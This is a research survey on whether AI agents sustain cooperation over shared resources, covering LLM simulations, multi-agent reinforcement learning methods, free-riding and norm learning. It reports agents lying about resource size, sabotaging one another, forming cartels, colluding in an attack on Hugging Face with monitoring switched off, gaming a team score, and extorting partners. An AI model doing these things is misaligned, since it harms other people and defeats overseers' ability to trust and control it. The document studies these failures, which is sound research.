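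Discussion helped the four models that could manage the resource in more than 10% of runs. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion, overuse by these models rose by about a fifth. More than half of what the agents said was negotiation, usually over a catch limit at or below the safe level, and only 1% was excuses or punishment. The agents could criticise an overfisher but could not fine one, so these experiments don't test who would bear the burden of punishing others.

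Agreements reached by talking were fairly fragile. The researchers let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and equality from 94.4% to 71.7%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to poor reasoning about long-term effects. When models had to choose a catch without talking to a group, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test strongly predicted survival in the full simulation (R² = 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit). But stronger models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation doesn't show that this skill made the difference.

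Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. The researchers describe this as moral reasoning of the form "what if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the safe limit, already calculated, so the improvement may have come from the number as much as from the moral idea.

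The models did better with fish than with sheep or pollution, although the underlying numbers were identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the other versions are harder because they involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass. Or the models may have read more about overfishing. The wording of the problem affected the outcome, which would not happen if the agents were just solving the equations.

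### When agents can't talk

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without letting the agents talk to each other. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) acted as households sharing an energy reserve. Their prompts told them to keep their own electricity running and did not mention preserving the reserve. No household could see what the others had taken. The reserve refilled fastest when it was at a middle level and more slowly as it ran down.

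All three models maintained the reserve when the group's needs did not exceed the reserve's fastest refill rate. When needs exceeded that rate by 10% or 20%, all three drained the reserve. In the 20% case, it fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, and the households later ran short of power.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. The researchers calculated that households that cared only about their own supply, but gave reasonable weight to the future, would have kept the reserve going. The models behaved like households that cared much less about later rounds. This comparison describes the group's behavior but not its cause. The models may have failed to foresee the decline, or they may have tended to deal with the current shortage first. The result also differs from Gathering, where patience made agents more aggressive. Heavy use damages an energy reserve, so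 patient households have a reason to use less, whereas a rival's absence in Gathering doesn't affect how fast the apples return.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. The company asked agents to manage queues of computing jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. Without a way to coordinate, the agents wrote background programs that requested a slot about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. These agents got in each other's way just by trying to get their own jobs accepted. In another Anthropic experiment, agents with conflicting instructions deliberately sabotaged one another.

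Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In a different experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. Asking more often helps one agent get through a queue, but it helps nobody when every agent does it. Each agent's choice may have been sensible given what it expected of the others, but those expectations were wrong. The agents apparently didn't predict that the other copies would probably do the same thing they did.

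Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Bandwidth recovers as soon as agents stop flooding it, but an overused fishery may not, so agents might have no chance to correct their mistake.

### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reused the GovSim lake scenario with eight newer models, mostly small ones. After discussing the catch, the agents could propose laws written as short computer programs. If a law passed a technical check and won a majority vote, it ran automatically every round. Laws could cap catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member. Each agent also needed 7 tons a round to survive.

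On a lake with plenty of fish, groups without laws got through all twelve rounds with nobody starving in 52.5% of 40 runs, compared with 75.0% of 40 runs for groups with laws. After correction for the number of comparisons Rehm made, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.211).

The models also failed in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and emptied the lake in less than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but most of its agents starved beside a full lake because they caught too little. They were restrained, but they didn't understand the lake well enough to feed themselves. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs. With laws, Haiku went from no successes to four in five, but Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one.

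Rehm then made the lake shrink until it could feed only four of the five agents. Groups without laws never avoided starvation, and groups with laws avoided it once in 40 runs. Expelling one agent would have left a group the lake could feed. Across all the lakes, about one proposal in six would have expelled an agent named on the ballot, but only 1.6% of those proposals passed. Agents were especially unwilling to remove themselves. When Qwen 3.5 122B learned that its own proposed rule would expel another agent, it voted for the rule 85% of the time, compared with 3% when the rule would expel Qwen itself.

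The form of the ballot strongly affected how agents voted. In a controlled test, they approved a law 8.3% of the time when the ballot named the agent the law would remove immediately, but approved the same law 54.7% of the time when the removal would come in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second group mentioned the removal in their written reasons, so they had noticed it.

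Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, helped agents on the shrinking lake. They avoided starvation in 27.5% of runs, always by reducing the group. Agents with a treasury stocked in advance avoided starvation at the same rate, almost always by sharing out the savings and keeping all five members. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, the rate was 15%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

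Rehm's results contain evidence of both reasoning and habit. Agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful and 34% when the lake could not feed everyone, so they responded to the state of the resource. But under the same severe scarcity, adding a sentence about duty to the community raised the figure to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. A designer could not rely on agents to make the same sacrifice after a small change in their instructions.

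### Ten agents in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a less controlled experiment. Emergence AI put ten prompted agents in a simulated town for about 15 days and repeated this with different models. Agents had to keep earning energy to stay alive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software still let agents do many of these things. Agents could also vote to share out resources or punish individuals, and proposals needed 70% approval to pass.

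All ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived without a recorded crime. The Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes. Grok 4.1 Fast's town collapsed after about four days and 183 crimes. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but all of them died within a week because they didn't take the actions needed to get energy. A town with mixed models recorded 352 crimes, and seven of its agents died.

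The towns started with the same roles and rules, so the different outcomes probably owe a lot to what each model had learned in training. But these tendencies weren't fixed, since Claude agents that had kept the law among themselves committed crimes in the mixed town. The agents in Claude's peaceful town also showed little sign of weighing alternatives. They cast 98% of their votes in favour of the proposal, which Emergence AI itself describes as rubber-stamping.

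The company says it ran each version several times with similar overall results, but the figures come from one run of each. It makes no causal claims about the models. The figures are also weak evidence about shared resources, because the GPT-5-mini agents died after failing to earn energy, and the company does not attribute their deaths to overuse of a shared resource.

### Unequal power over the stock

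In most of these experiments the agents had equal rights. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one prompted agent more power than the other three. The group shares a pool of $120, and whatever remains after each round doubles, up to the same limit. An agent's payoff for the round is

z/3 + (what remains in the pool)/4,

where z is the amount it takes. Taking $3 therefore earns an agent 1 point and costs all four agents 0.75 each. The taker gains 0.25 overall and the group loses 2, even before the effect on later rounds. Unlike GovSim, this game pays agents directly for what they leave behind, which makes restraint easier.

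A boss chooses after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. A king can take everything that is left. In the last version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted twelve rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
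| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most models therefore preserved the pool when the agents were equals and ruined it when one agent could take as much as it liked. Each cell covers only five runs, but across all eleven models Borah tested, the more an agent in charge took, the sooner the pool collapsed.

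An agent can work out a sustainable amount and still take more. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in every question, yet as king it took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed after one round. Piatti and colleagues' explanation, that models fail because they can't foresee the consequences, may fit the models of 2024 but doesn't fit this result.

The kings played by GPT-4o and o3 showed the clearest signs of planning in these experiments. In runs where the pool lasted to the end, they took little in the early rounds and a large share in the final one, when they no longer needed to preserve the pool. A simple habit of moderation would have continued through the last round, so their restraint depended on expecting more rounds.

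The prompted agents in Dai, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) could settle on an authority themselves, whereas Borah's had no say in whether to have a king. They had to survive on limited food and land, and each day they chose whether to farm, trade or fight others for resources. They came to submit to an authority, which matches Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century theory that people without a government live in constant danger and so agree to obey a ruler.

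Dai and colleagues designed the simulation to explore that theory, and language models' training data almost certainly includes many accounts of it. The agents may have worked out that obedience would make them safer, or they may have repeated a pattern from those accounts. One test would be to offer them a ruler who takes nearly everything, as the kings played by GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini did, and see whether they still submit.

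## Which rewards and training partners make cooperation last?

Agents trained only on their own rewards usually learn to defect against each other, even when both would gain from lasting cooperation. Changing the rewards, the learning algorithm or the training partners has produced cooperation in small games. The simplest methods create agents that cooperate with anyone, which makes them easy to exploit. Methods that teach agents to retaliate protect them better but don't work in every training run.

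A simple prisoner's dilemma shows how the problem starts. In each round, a player can either defect, which earns them 1 point, or cooperate, which gives the other player 3. The table shows one player's points for each combination of choices.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating in a single round, but cooperation can be stable over many rounds. Against a tit-for-tat player, a single defection gains 1 point now and loses 3 in the next round, so it is a net loss if the next round counts for more than a third as much as this one.

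Learners rarely find this solution on their own. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out that an ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Early in training, both agents act almost at random, so neither one's move has much effect on what the other does next, and defecting earns about 1 point more. Training therefore pushes both towards defection. Once both defect, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1, so it has no incentive to continue. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of such learners from scratch, in a version where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. The agents averaged −1.98 per round.

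### A share in each other's rewards

The most direct remedy is to give each agent a stake in what the others earn. In the scheme of Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σⱼ rⱼ,

where the sum covers every agent except i. In the two-player game above, cooperating costs an agent 1 point, which now counts as s, and gives its partner 3 points, which now count as 3(1 − s). Cooperation is better when 3(1 − s) > s, or s < 3/4. Each player must therefore put more than a quarter of the weight on the other's reward.

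| Share kept (s) | Other cooperates: cooperate / defect | Other defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 / 2.4 | 1.6 / 1 |

Larger groups usually need to share more. In the lake example, overfishing raises one agent's reward by 6 and lowers the other three agents' rewards by 4 each, so the agents would have to keep less than 40% of their own rewards to remove the incentive to overfish. Knowing who affects whom can let players share less. If three players stand in a ring and each can help only the next, sharing equally with the other two works only when they keep less than 60% of their own rewards. They can keep up to 75% if each shares only with the player that can help it.

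Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the threshold in games too complicated to solve by hand. They trained agents selfishly, then gradually lowered the share of its own reward each agent kept until the group recovered. In an orchard that can run out of apples, groups of two to four selfish agents managed well, but groups of five to seven exhausted it. Seven agents collected 295 apples when they kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, an agent's own apple counts two and a half times as much to it as an apple picked by another agent. In a second game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and the threshold was about 25%. One agent there cleaned full-time, and its only reward was its share of the others' apples. Agents that had never learned to act selfishly towards others could cooperate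 while keeping slightly more of their rewards, but they took longer to learn to do so.

Sharing rewards requires a common unit, measurable for every agent, and either a binding agreement or a designer who mixes the rewards. It also lets a selfish newcomer exploit the agents. In the bottom row of the table, cooperating is better even against a defector, because the defector's 4 points count towards the cooperator's reward. A newcomer that learns only from its own reward can therefore take 4 points every round and leave the cooperator with 0 of its own.

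This weakness depends on the game. In a stag hunt, two players earn 2 each by hunting together, while a player that forages alone earns 1 whatever the other does. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) reports that giving one of two trained agents a stake in the other's reward helped almost as much as giving both a stake. When one player reliably hunts, the other earns more by hunting too, so even a selfish partner cooperates.

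### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a different adjustment from behavioural economics. Their agents lose reward whenever earnings are unequal:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

N is the number of agents. The α term applies when others earn more than agent i, and the β term when they earn less. Hughes and colleagues compare these terms to envy and guilt, respectively.

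In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 − 4β, so cooperating is better if β is above 1/4. Against a defector, cooperating gives −4α and defecting gives 1, so defecting is better whatever the weights. Enough guilt therefore makes mutual cooperation stable, but mutual defection remains stable too. Envy makes being exploited worse and gives agents a reason to punish if the game lets them.

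Rewards in longer games arrive at different times, so the agents compare running totals in which older rewards count for less and less. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents from scratch on an orchard game and a river-cleaning game. Any agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

Guilt worked in the river game, where two of the five agents took on most of the cleaning, but it helped only a little in the orchard. A single envious agent kept the orchard going by fining agents that overharvested, though the fines wasted a large part of the group's gains. Envy did not help in the river game, since an idle agent doesn't learn from a fine that cleaning leads to rewards. When the researchers delayed the guilt and envy terms in the reward, the benefits disappeared. The terms apparently work by giving agents an immediate signal of damage that would otherwise reduce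 their rewards much later.

Every agent has to see what all the others are earning. The researchers call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because the method worked only when most of the group had the guilt term. A selfish newcomer could stay among the apples while the rest cleaned. An envious agent can fine such a newcomer, unless the newcomer can hide its earnings. But envy responds to wealth rather than misconduct, and in a separate two-player test, envious agents removed apples from a neighbour that had started with more, although they gained nothing by it.

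### Anticipating how a partner learns

Foerster and colleagues' own remedy leaves the agent selfish but has it allow for its partner's learning. They named it LOLA, for learning with opponent-learning awareness, and it was the first of several methods now known as *opponent shaping*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' weights, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the update it expects its partner to make next. The resulting change is

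Δθ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here δ and η are step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the rates of change with respect to the weights of agents 1 and 2. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter its partner's next update, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from that alteration. If retaliating now teaches the partner to cooperate later, the second term favours retaliation even when it brings no immediate reward.

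Pairs of LOLA agents learned something like tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners, and scored an average of −1.06 per round. When LOLA agents had to estimate the rates of change from sampled games, they learned it 66% of the time and averaged −1.17. In a harder game, two agents collect coins of two colours, and an agent loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, while ordinary learners took any coin they could reach.

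That result required access to the partner's weights, which a rival is unlikely to share. When agents had to infer the weights from behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because the method assumes they can shape others without having to adapt to others' shaping.

A selfish newcomer that learns in the ordinary way does badly against LOLA, averaging −1.54 per round to LOLA's −1.28. An opponent that anticipated LOLA's own updates scored no better than LOLA, and both scored lower than two LOLA agents would have. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent that searched more widely could find a weakness in LOLA. LOLA agents cooperate to raise their own reward, not out of concern for their partners, so they can also use shaping to exploit a partner where that brings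 more reward. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that trained language models exploited their opponents in competitive games and steered them towards mutual benefit in cooperative ones.

### Teaching language models to reciprocate

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper form. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than what the agent could expect on average in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

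A¹ₜ + βγ × (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) × A²ₜ,

where the sum runs over earlier steps k, γ discounts older ones and β sets the strength of the effect. The bracket records how well things have recently gone for agent 1, and A²ₜ is the partner's current advantage. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and the current action is worth +1 to the partner. If the bracket is +2, the action gets a bonus of 1, and if it is −2, the action loses 1. Agents therefore learn to help partners after good experiences and to hurt them after bad ones. In small networks, the resulting policy closely resembled tit-for-tat. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, which adds up the extra term over all the other agents.

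Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. Constant mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the term doesn't help agents leave it once they are stuck there. The method affects which equilibrium agents reach in the first place.

Piche and colleagues, whose language models had turned greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, with Advantage Alignment. They designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which both players receive a private rock, paper or scissors hand each round. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message and then requests a number of coins. If the requests exceed the supply, the game scales them down. Both players do best over time if they report their hands truthfully and let the winner take all the coins. Models trained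 with ordinary reinforcement learning reported their hands honestly but asked for all the coins.

The table gives average rewards per round. The cooperators are models trained on the sum of both players' rewards, which is equivalent to reward sharing with s = 1/2.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
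| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training on the summed reward gave the best results when every agent was trained this way, and the worst when a greedy agent joined. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment achieved a smaller joint gain but were better protected against greedy agents. They also learned to take moderate advantage of partners that never retaliate.

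Piche and colleagues then trained greedy learners against opponents whose weights stayed fixed. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly, the learner began to win after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the learner found no such weakness to exploit and learned to cooperate.

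The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents. Another model, Olmo 3 7B, began producing malformed text in all three attempts, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for it. The algorithm also needs every agent's advantages during training, so one organisation must be able to see all the agents' rewards. After training, each agent needs only its own observations.

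### Unfamiliar partners

Choosing different training partners may achieve a similar result without access to anyone else's rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything so far, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. Agents weren't told which kind they faced and had to work it out from the opponent's moves. The learners came to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms. They defected when the researchers removed the fixed-strategy opponents or told the agents who their opponent was.

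Weis and colleagues explain this with further experiments. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and adapt within a single game. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to *extort* it, which means rewarding cooperation just enough that the victim's best reply is to cooperate more, while keeping the larger share. When the researchers trained two extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. Between two sellers, such cooperation could mean collusion on prices.

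An agent trained this way needs only the record of its own games. But a newcomer can exploit its ability to adapt, as the extortion experiment shows.

Weis and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to large language models, which already adapt to the text they are given. Piche's experiments suggest that training against old opponents may not be enough. The models in those experiments trained partly against stored earlier versions of themselves, and in one game removing these partners brought rewards back down to the greedy level. But every run that used the stored versions without the Advantage Alignment term also ended in greedy play. Earlier copies of one model are probably much less varied than randomly chosen strategies, so a wider range of partners might still work.

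### When a team shares one reward

If each of n agents keeps s = 1/n of its reward, they all receive the same team reward and none can gain at the group's expense. But shared rewards often produce agents that contribute little. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes these "lazy agents" as a persistent problem in both older systems and teams of language models.

One cause is that the reward carries too little information. When a team of four succeeds, training strengthens whatever each agent did, including doing nothing, even if no agent has an incentive to shirk. The other cause is an incentive problem that economists call *moral hazard*. An agent bears the whole cost of an effort that others can't easily observe, but receives only part of the benefit. In Bengt Holmström's model, extra effort is worthwhile for the team when it adds more to output than it costs,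 but the agent gains only if its own share of that addition exceeds the cost. If a check costs 1 and adds 3 to the team's output, an agent with a quarter share gets back 0.75 and will skip the check.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested how prompted models respond to this incentive. An agent could earn 0.35 points by answering a question of its own, or give that up and pay a fee k to uncover a danger in its partner's task. With scripted partners that always did their part, paying was better for the agent only if its share of the team reward exceeded 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this boundary almost exactly, never paying just below it and always paying just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46% of the cases where doing so left it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, though both had calculated the payoffs correctly. Fable 5 helped much less when its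 partner was another model that might not do its part, paying only 6% of the time at a fee of 0.15.

Some prompted models withhold help even when they would lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 often treated information its teammates needed as something to bargain with, although it was instructed to pursue a cooperative goal.

Better measurement of each agent's contribution can reduce free-riding. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with what it would have been without one agent, and trains that agent on the difference. This often helped pairs of language models solve mathematics problems, though the gains varied between models and datasets. *COSAC* (2026) estimates credit for each agent in a trained team of four small language models answering ten science questions. When the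 reward required the team to agree on the correct answer, individual credit raised the final score from 0.84 to 0.91. When the reward depended on each agent being correct, sharing it across the team did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

A more thorough measure, the Shapley value, averages an agent's contribution over all the smaller teams it could have joined. Twenty agents can form more than a million different teams, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the method as unworkable at the team sizes used in industry.

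Even an accurate team score may not teach agents to help each other. Malenfant had one model, Muse Spark 1.1, repeatedly rewrite its own instructions to raise the score, with no change to its weights. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents paid to check for danger fell from 51% to almost zero. The model had detected that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant changed where the danger was, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another.

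### Hazards of three training regimes

Developers of commercial models now train agents to work in groups, and the choice of reward affects what can go wrong. In August 2026, Anderson compared three kinds of training in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems.

| Training | Hazard that Anderson expects | Observed by August 2026? |
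|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative: agents work towards one goal, often as subordinates of a coordinating agent | Agents abandon their own task for the group's, which makes large-scale collusion more likely | Yes, though the role of training is uncertain |
| | Compressed messages that people can't interpret | No case cited |
| Relative performance: agents share a task, and those judged to have contributed more earn more | Free-riding, false claims of credit, hiding work so that others can't take it | No case cited from this kind of training |
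| Competitive: agents gain at each other's expense | Conflict, attempts to gain power over other agents, exploitation | Yes, in a simulated business |
| | Less willingness to accept correction | No case cited |

The main evidence on cooperative training comes from a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attackers were OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because others were already taking part. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents as subordinates played an important role. But OpenAI had also switched off monitoring for those evaluations and used models with weakened refusals, and the agents that joined had probably been looking for ways to cheat already. The attack shows that agents can collude this way, but it is unclear how much cooperative training contributed.

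Claude models lied and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between simulated vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8. This suggests that the training caused the behavior, although learning to resist hostile agents isn't quite the same as competing with them for a reward.

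Anderson's warning about relative-performance training conflicts with the hope that individual credit will stop free-riding. Whether individual credit does so probably depends on how the designer measures contributions. An agent can't easily fake how much its removal would affect the correctness of an answer, but it can try to impress a grader that reads its account of the work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* also tests a second method that includes agents' assessments of themselves and their peers, and limits this problem by keeping the task result as the dominant part of the reward. Anderson doubts that adding another language model to watch for bad behavior would be enough. As long as that behavior earns more reward, training will favor agents that hide it better.

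## Can agents learn a norm from being punished?

Agents can learn a norm from seeing who punishes whom, even if the designer never writes the norm into their rewards. In small simulated worlds, trained agents with a built-in motive to punish what others punish have developed shared norms and earned more as a result. But the norm a group develops depends partly on chance and can suit nobody. Prompted language models have so far been poor at learning unfamiliar norms this way and often copy habits that nobody enforces.

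Sharing rewards, or feeling guilt about unequal ones, requires agents to know what the others earn. Companies may want to keep that private, and people can't report their rewards from moment to moment. Punishment is easier to observe. For example, human drivers and self-driving cars can honk at bad driving and hear each other's horns.

### Predicting what the group will punish

Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents from scratch in worlds with a public record of punishment. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives every entry.

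Each agent has two neural networks. One is a classifier that takes a scene and estimates the probability p that the group would punish the agent in it. Training reduces −log p for scenes that led to punishment and −log(1 − p) for scenes that didn't. For example, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if punishment follows and 2.3 if it doesn't, so training moves the estimates towards what the group does.

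The other network is the policy. Besides the reward from food, it receives a built-in reward or penalty for punishing, depending on the classifier's estimate.

| Agent's choice | p is at least 0.5 | p is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | +α | −β |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 |

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so careless shooting carried a large penalty. The built-in reward gives agents a reason to punish, and the shared record leads them to punish the same things. Agents learn to obey the norm without any such reward, because a hit freezes them for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes them from the game for a while.

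The researchers used two games in which agents have to agree on what work to do and then do it. In one, sixteen agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so the group does best with a single colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, while none get extra reward from blue. All of them would rather eat than plant. In the other game, apples grow only if agents clean up much more of one kind of pollution than of another. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest planting or cleaning and can turn grey when it eats, so the others can see which agents aren't working.

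Groups with the classifier and the motive to punish earned more in both games than groups that used the same learning algorithm without them, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. In the berry game, they fired about as often as the other groups, so they did better by choosing different targets. They punished idlers and agents that planted an unpopular colour more than agents that planted the popular one.

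### Settling on the wrong berry

Early in training, agents fire almost at random, and the classifier amplifies whatever pattern happens to appear. If a group begins by planting blue and punishing idlers, its agents learn that planting blue is safe, and the group can stay with blue, as several of Vinitsky's groups did. Switching to red would have doubled the value of each berry for half the agents and left the other half no worse off once the new berries had grown. But a single agent that plants red in a blue group mostly gets punished.

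The record also mixes punishment with ordinary attacks, because agents fire at rivals to get their berries. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the first pattern the classifiers learned may have been simply "zap an agent if it might compete with you over a visible berry". A rival could exploit this confusion.

Keeping the classifier up to date was another problem. The researchers stopped training it after 50 million steps, because when they let training continue, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They suggest two possible causes. Once agents stop committing an offence, the record gains no new examples of agents being punished for it, and the classifier may stop recognizing it as an offence. Or stray shots at cooperative agents may train the classifier to label cooperation as something the group disapproves of. Stopping the training prevents both, but an agent with a frozen classifier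 can't learn its group's new norms if they change.

Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves earned more than agents without a classifier, but less than agents with a complete public record of punishments.

### How a pointless rule can help

Vinitsky's agents had to work out what the norm was. In Köster's berry world, the experimenters chose the taboo and rewarded agents for enforcing it, so the agents only had to learn how to punish and comply. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) compared three versions of that world in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*: one with no taboo, one with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and one with the same taboo plus another on a harmless berry. They call the extra taboo a *silly rule*, meaning one with no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

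Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because its delayed effect was too hard to trace back to it. When eating the berry was taboo, other agents punished the eater long before the poison took effect, so the punishment was easier to connect to the berry. Groups with a taboo ended up earning more than groups without one, despite the losses from punishment.

Groups with the silly rule learned fastest. Between roughly 300 and 500 million training steps, they earned clearly more than groups with only the useful taboo. The advantage faded after that, so the silly rule seems to help agents only while they are learning.

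Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice at punishing. Agents have to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately, but chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever rule it broke. Two taboos produce more violations early on, so agents get more practice at punishing and become better at it sooner. Breaking either rule then brings quicker and more certain punishment, and agents learn to avoid the poison faster.

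Tests on individual agents support the first part of this explanation. The researchers froze agents' weights and put them one at a time in an empty room with a marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule attacked the marked agent more readily. Evidence for the later steps is weaker. Among groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). Among groups with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily arise by chance with 15 groups. A more direct test would give agents extra practice at punishing without adding a rule.

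The silly rule also makes agents lose time learning to avoid a harmless berry, and each correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, the value of five berries. The silly rule helps on balance only if the group also has an important rule that is hard to learn and that agents aren't yet good at enforcing.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives a different reason for having silly rules, which is that they help members learn whether others will enforce the group's rules. The paper models a group whose members can leave if they stop trusting the others to do so. In each encounter, one member is the potential victim of a violation and another is a bystander. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is willing to punish and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing, but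 still finds out whether the bystander would have punished.

Members estimate the chance of enforcement from the share of bystanders they have met who were willing to enforce the rules. If silly rules govern a fraction d of encounters, a member meets 1/(1 − d) bystanders for every important encounter. When d is 0.9, that is ten bystanders, so members learn most of what they know about enforcement from silly-rule encounters, where they have nothing to lose.

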